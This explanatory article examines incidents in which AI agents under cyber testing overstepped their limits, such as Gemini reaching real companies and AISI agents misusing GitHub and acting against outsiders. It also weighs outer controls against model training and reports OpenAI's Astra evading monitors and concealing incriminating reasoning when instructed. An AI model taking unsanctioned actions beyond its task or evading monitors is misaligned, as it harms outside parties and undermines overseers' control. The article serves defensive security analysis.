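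A better check of the fictional company's name would not have been enough. Gemini reached two of the three companies while searching the internet for that name, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. New websites also appear all the time, so a name that is safe when a tester designs the exercise may not be safe a few months later. Irregular now wants to recheck names before each run.

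A misunderstanding may have contributed to the problem. An unnamed source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests usually have internet access. Each side may have expected the other to limit that access.

### Which outer controls were missing

In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf names four controls that he thinks were missing from the Gemini test: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent check before each action. Assaraf is chief executive of Coralogix, a software company that builds guardrails for agents, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. His list is still useful for comparing the two cases.

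| Control | AISI runs | Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Switched off on purpose for the internet, but in place for AISI's own systems | Misconfigured |
| List of permitted targets | Absent | Only in the instructions, with nothing to enforce it |
| Narrow credentials | Would probably have helped little | Would probably have helped little |
| Approval or a check before an action | Absent | Absent, according to Assaraf |

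For Gemini, working network isolation would have been enough. AISI's agents needed the internet for their tools, so AISI would have had to limit the addresses they could reach. It already did this in all its other evaluations and is now adding such limits to its cyber ranges. But a list of allowed addresses can be too coarse. AISI's agents misused GitHub, where developers publish code. If they also needed to download tools from GitHub, allowing the site might have let them post there too, much as with approved domains in Claude Code's sandbox.

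Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do with the access its operator gives it. They would probably have made little difference here, because the agents reached outside systems without using credentials from the testers.

A check before each action is hard to build for a hacking test. Irregular notes that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out in the simulation. A check that looks only at the type of action would therefore wrongly block a very large number of actions. Checking the target is easier, because the model is allowed to attack simulated servers but not real companies.

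In AISI's most serious case, the maintainer of the open-source project provided the missing approval step. A member of the public suspected that some of the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, participants let through 86% of dangerous commands, which suggests how unreliable such alertness can be, although reviewing a stranger's code is a different task.

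### Why 8% is not a failure rate for deployed wrappers

AISI's 8% is the share of runs, under unusual conditions, in which an agent attempted something forbidden when no guardrail was there to stop it. It therefore doesn't measure how often a working guardrail would have failed.

The conditions were also far from ordinary use. The agents had a difficult hacking task, sometimes with a faulty prompt, and the classifiers were off. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

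The 10 runs were not independent of each other either. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and material online that later agents found and used. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

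Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, less than one eight-hundredth of AISI's rate. Such rates depend heavily on the test, and the two organisations used different tasks and probably counted different things. Irregular's audit was also still under way when it published the figure.

A deployed agent could do better or worse than AISI's agents did. It usually has more guardrails, but it may also have real credentials and access to customer data. Even if only 1 in 10,000 runs went wrong, a million runs would produce about 100 incidents. The tests show that capable agents can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to, so a developer can't assume that an agent will stay within its task just because nobody is attacking it.

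### Outer controls or better-trained models

People disagree about where protection should come from. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, emphasise controls outside the model. The main principle of their guidance, quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, is "The model is never the control." They wrote the guidance with three AWS security specialists for companies that already run agents or are building them.

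Their most important recommendation is to refuse tool calls by default. A policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent examines each call, including what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong, and blocks whatever the rules don't permit. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. If an agent crosses a set threshold, an automatic cut-off suspends it without human confirmation. AWS's *Agentic security* adds that every agent should have its own identity and temporary credentials with limited permissions.

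A check that refuses actions by default has a clear advantage over a list of banned actions, because nobody has to predict what the agent will try. AISI did not anticipate that its agents would target real people, so it could hardly have banned each thing they did in advance. But the check covers only actions that reach it, so a developer also needs to limit network access for the programs that an agent starts.

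The guidance also warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, a way to communicate externally and exposure to untrusted content, a combination that lets an attacker steal data through prompt injection. Avoiding this combination would not have prevented AISI's incident, where the danger was what the agents did to outsiders. An agent with internet access can cause such harm without having access to sensitive data.

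OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors all use of Astra with tools and has tightened the isolation of its internal systems.

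Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, drew a similar lesson from the Gemini test. She said the incidents highlight "the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google did not consider the behaviour misaligned, because the model stopped when it recognised the mistake. Assaraf finds it encouraging that Gemini stopped, but objects that it crossed the boundary before it did so.

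There is some evidence that the choice of model matters. In AISI's runs, five models did nothing unsanctioned with the same open internet access, although each had only a few runs and the prompts were not always correct. A better-behaved model also protects against harms that no rule covers. But a well-intentioned model can still overstep if it misunderstands its situation, whereas a network limit works regardless of what the model understands. Irregular says that the models in its tests mistook real systems for part of the simulation, and AISI can't be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

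OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. Even so, they are a reason not to replace firm access limits with monitoring.

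Koch, writing before these incidents, treats guardrails as one part of governing an agent, alongside its design, human decisions and later audits. A rule belongs in a guardrail if it is precise, the facts needed to apply it are available before the agent acts, and a later review would come too late. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, code can check that a supplier is on the approved list and send any purchase above €5,000 to a person. Checking that the agent ranks suppliers fairly requires periodic audits instead. By this standard, AISI's decision to allow internet access was a design decision that it should have settled before any agent started. AISI says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

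These positions overlap, since AWS also recommends several layers and OpenAI uses isolation and monitoring. They differ mainly on what to assume when a control fails. AISI now favors the outer controls on this point, arguing that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### Official guidance

Cybersecurity agencies had called for tight limits on agents before the summer's disclosures. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data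 or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

That is much stricter than common practice. A coding agent that runs with a developer's full access, or a service agent that can issue refunds, would be hard to reconcile with it. It is also hard to apply to security tests, which must give a model realistic opportunities to do damage. Irregular argues that some tests lose their value without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic but will now require a specific reason for internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions outside the task during a test.

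Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the AISI incident by calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that relying only on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

Bhushan cites an August 2026 analysis by NIST, the US standards institute, which favours credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular service. It also favours ways to pass on the limits of the original authorisation when one program calls another. Bhushan would go further and have each system check who delegated the task and whether the action still falls within it. An agent that hands work to a second agent could then give it no permissions beyond its own.
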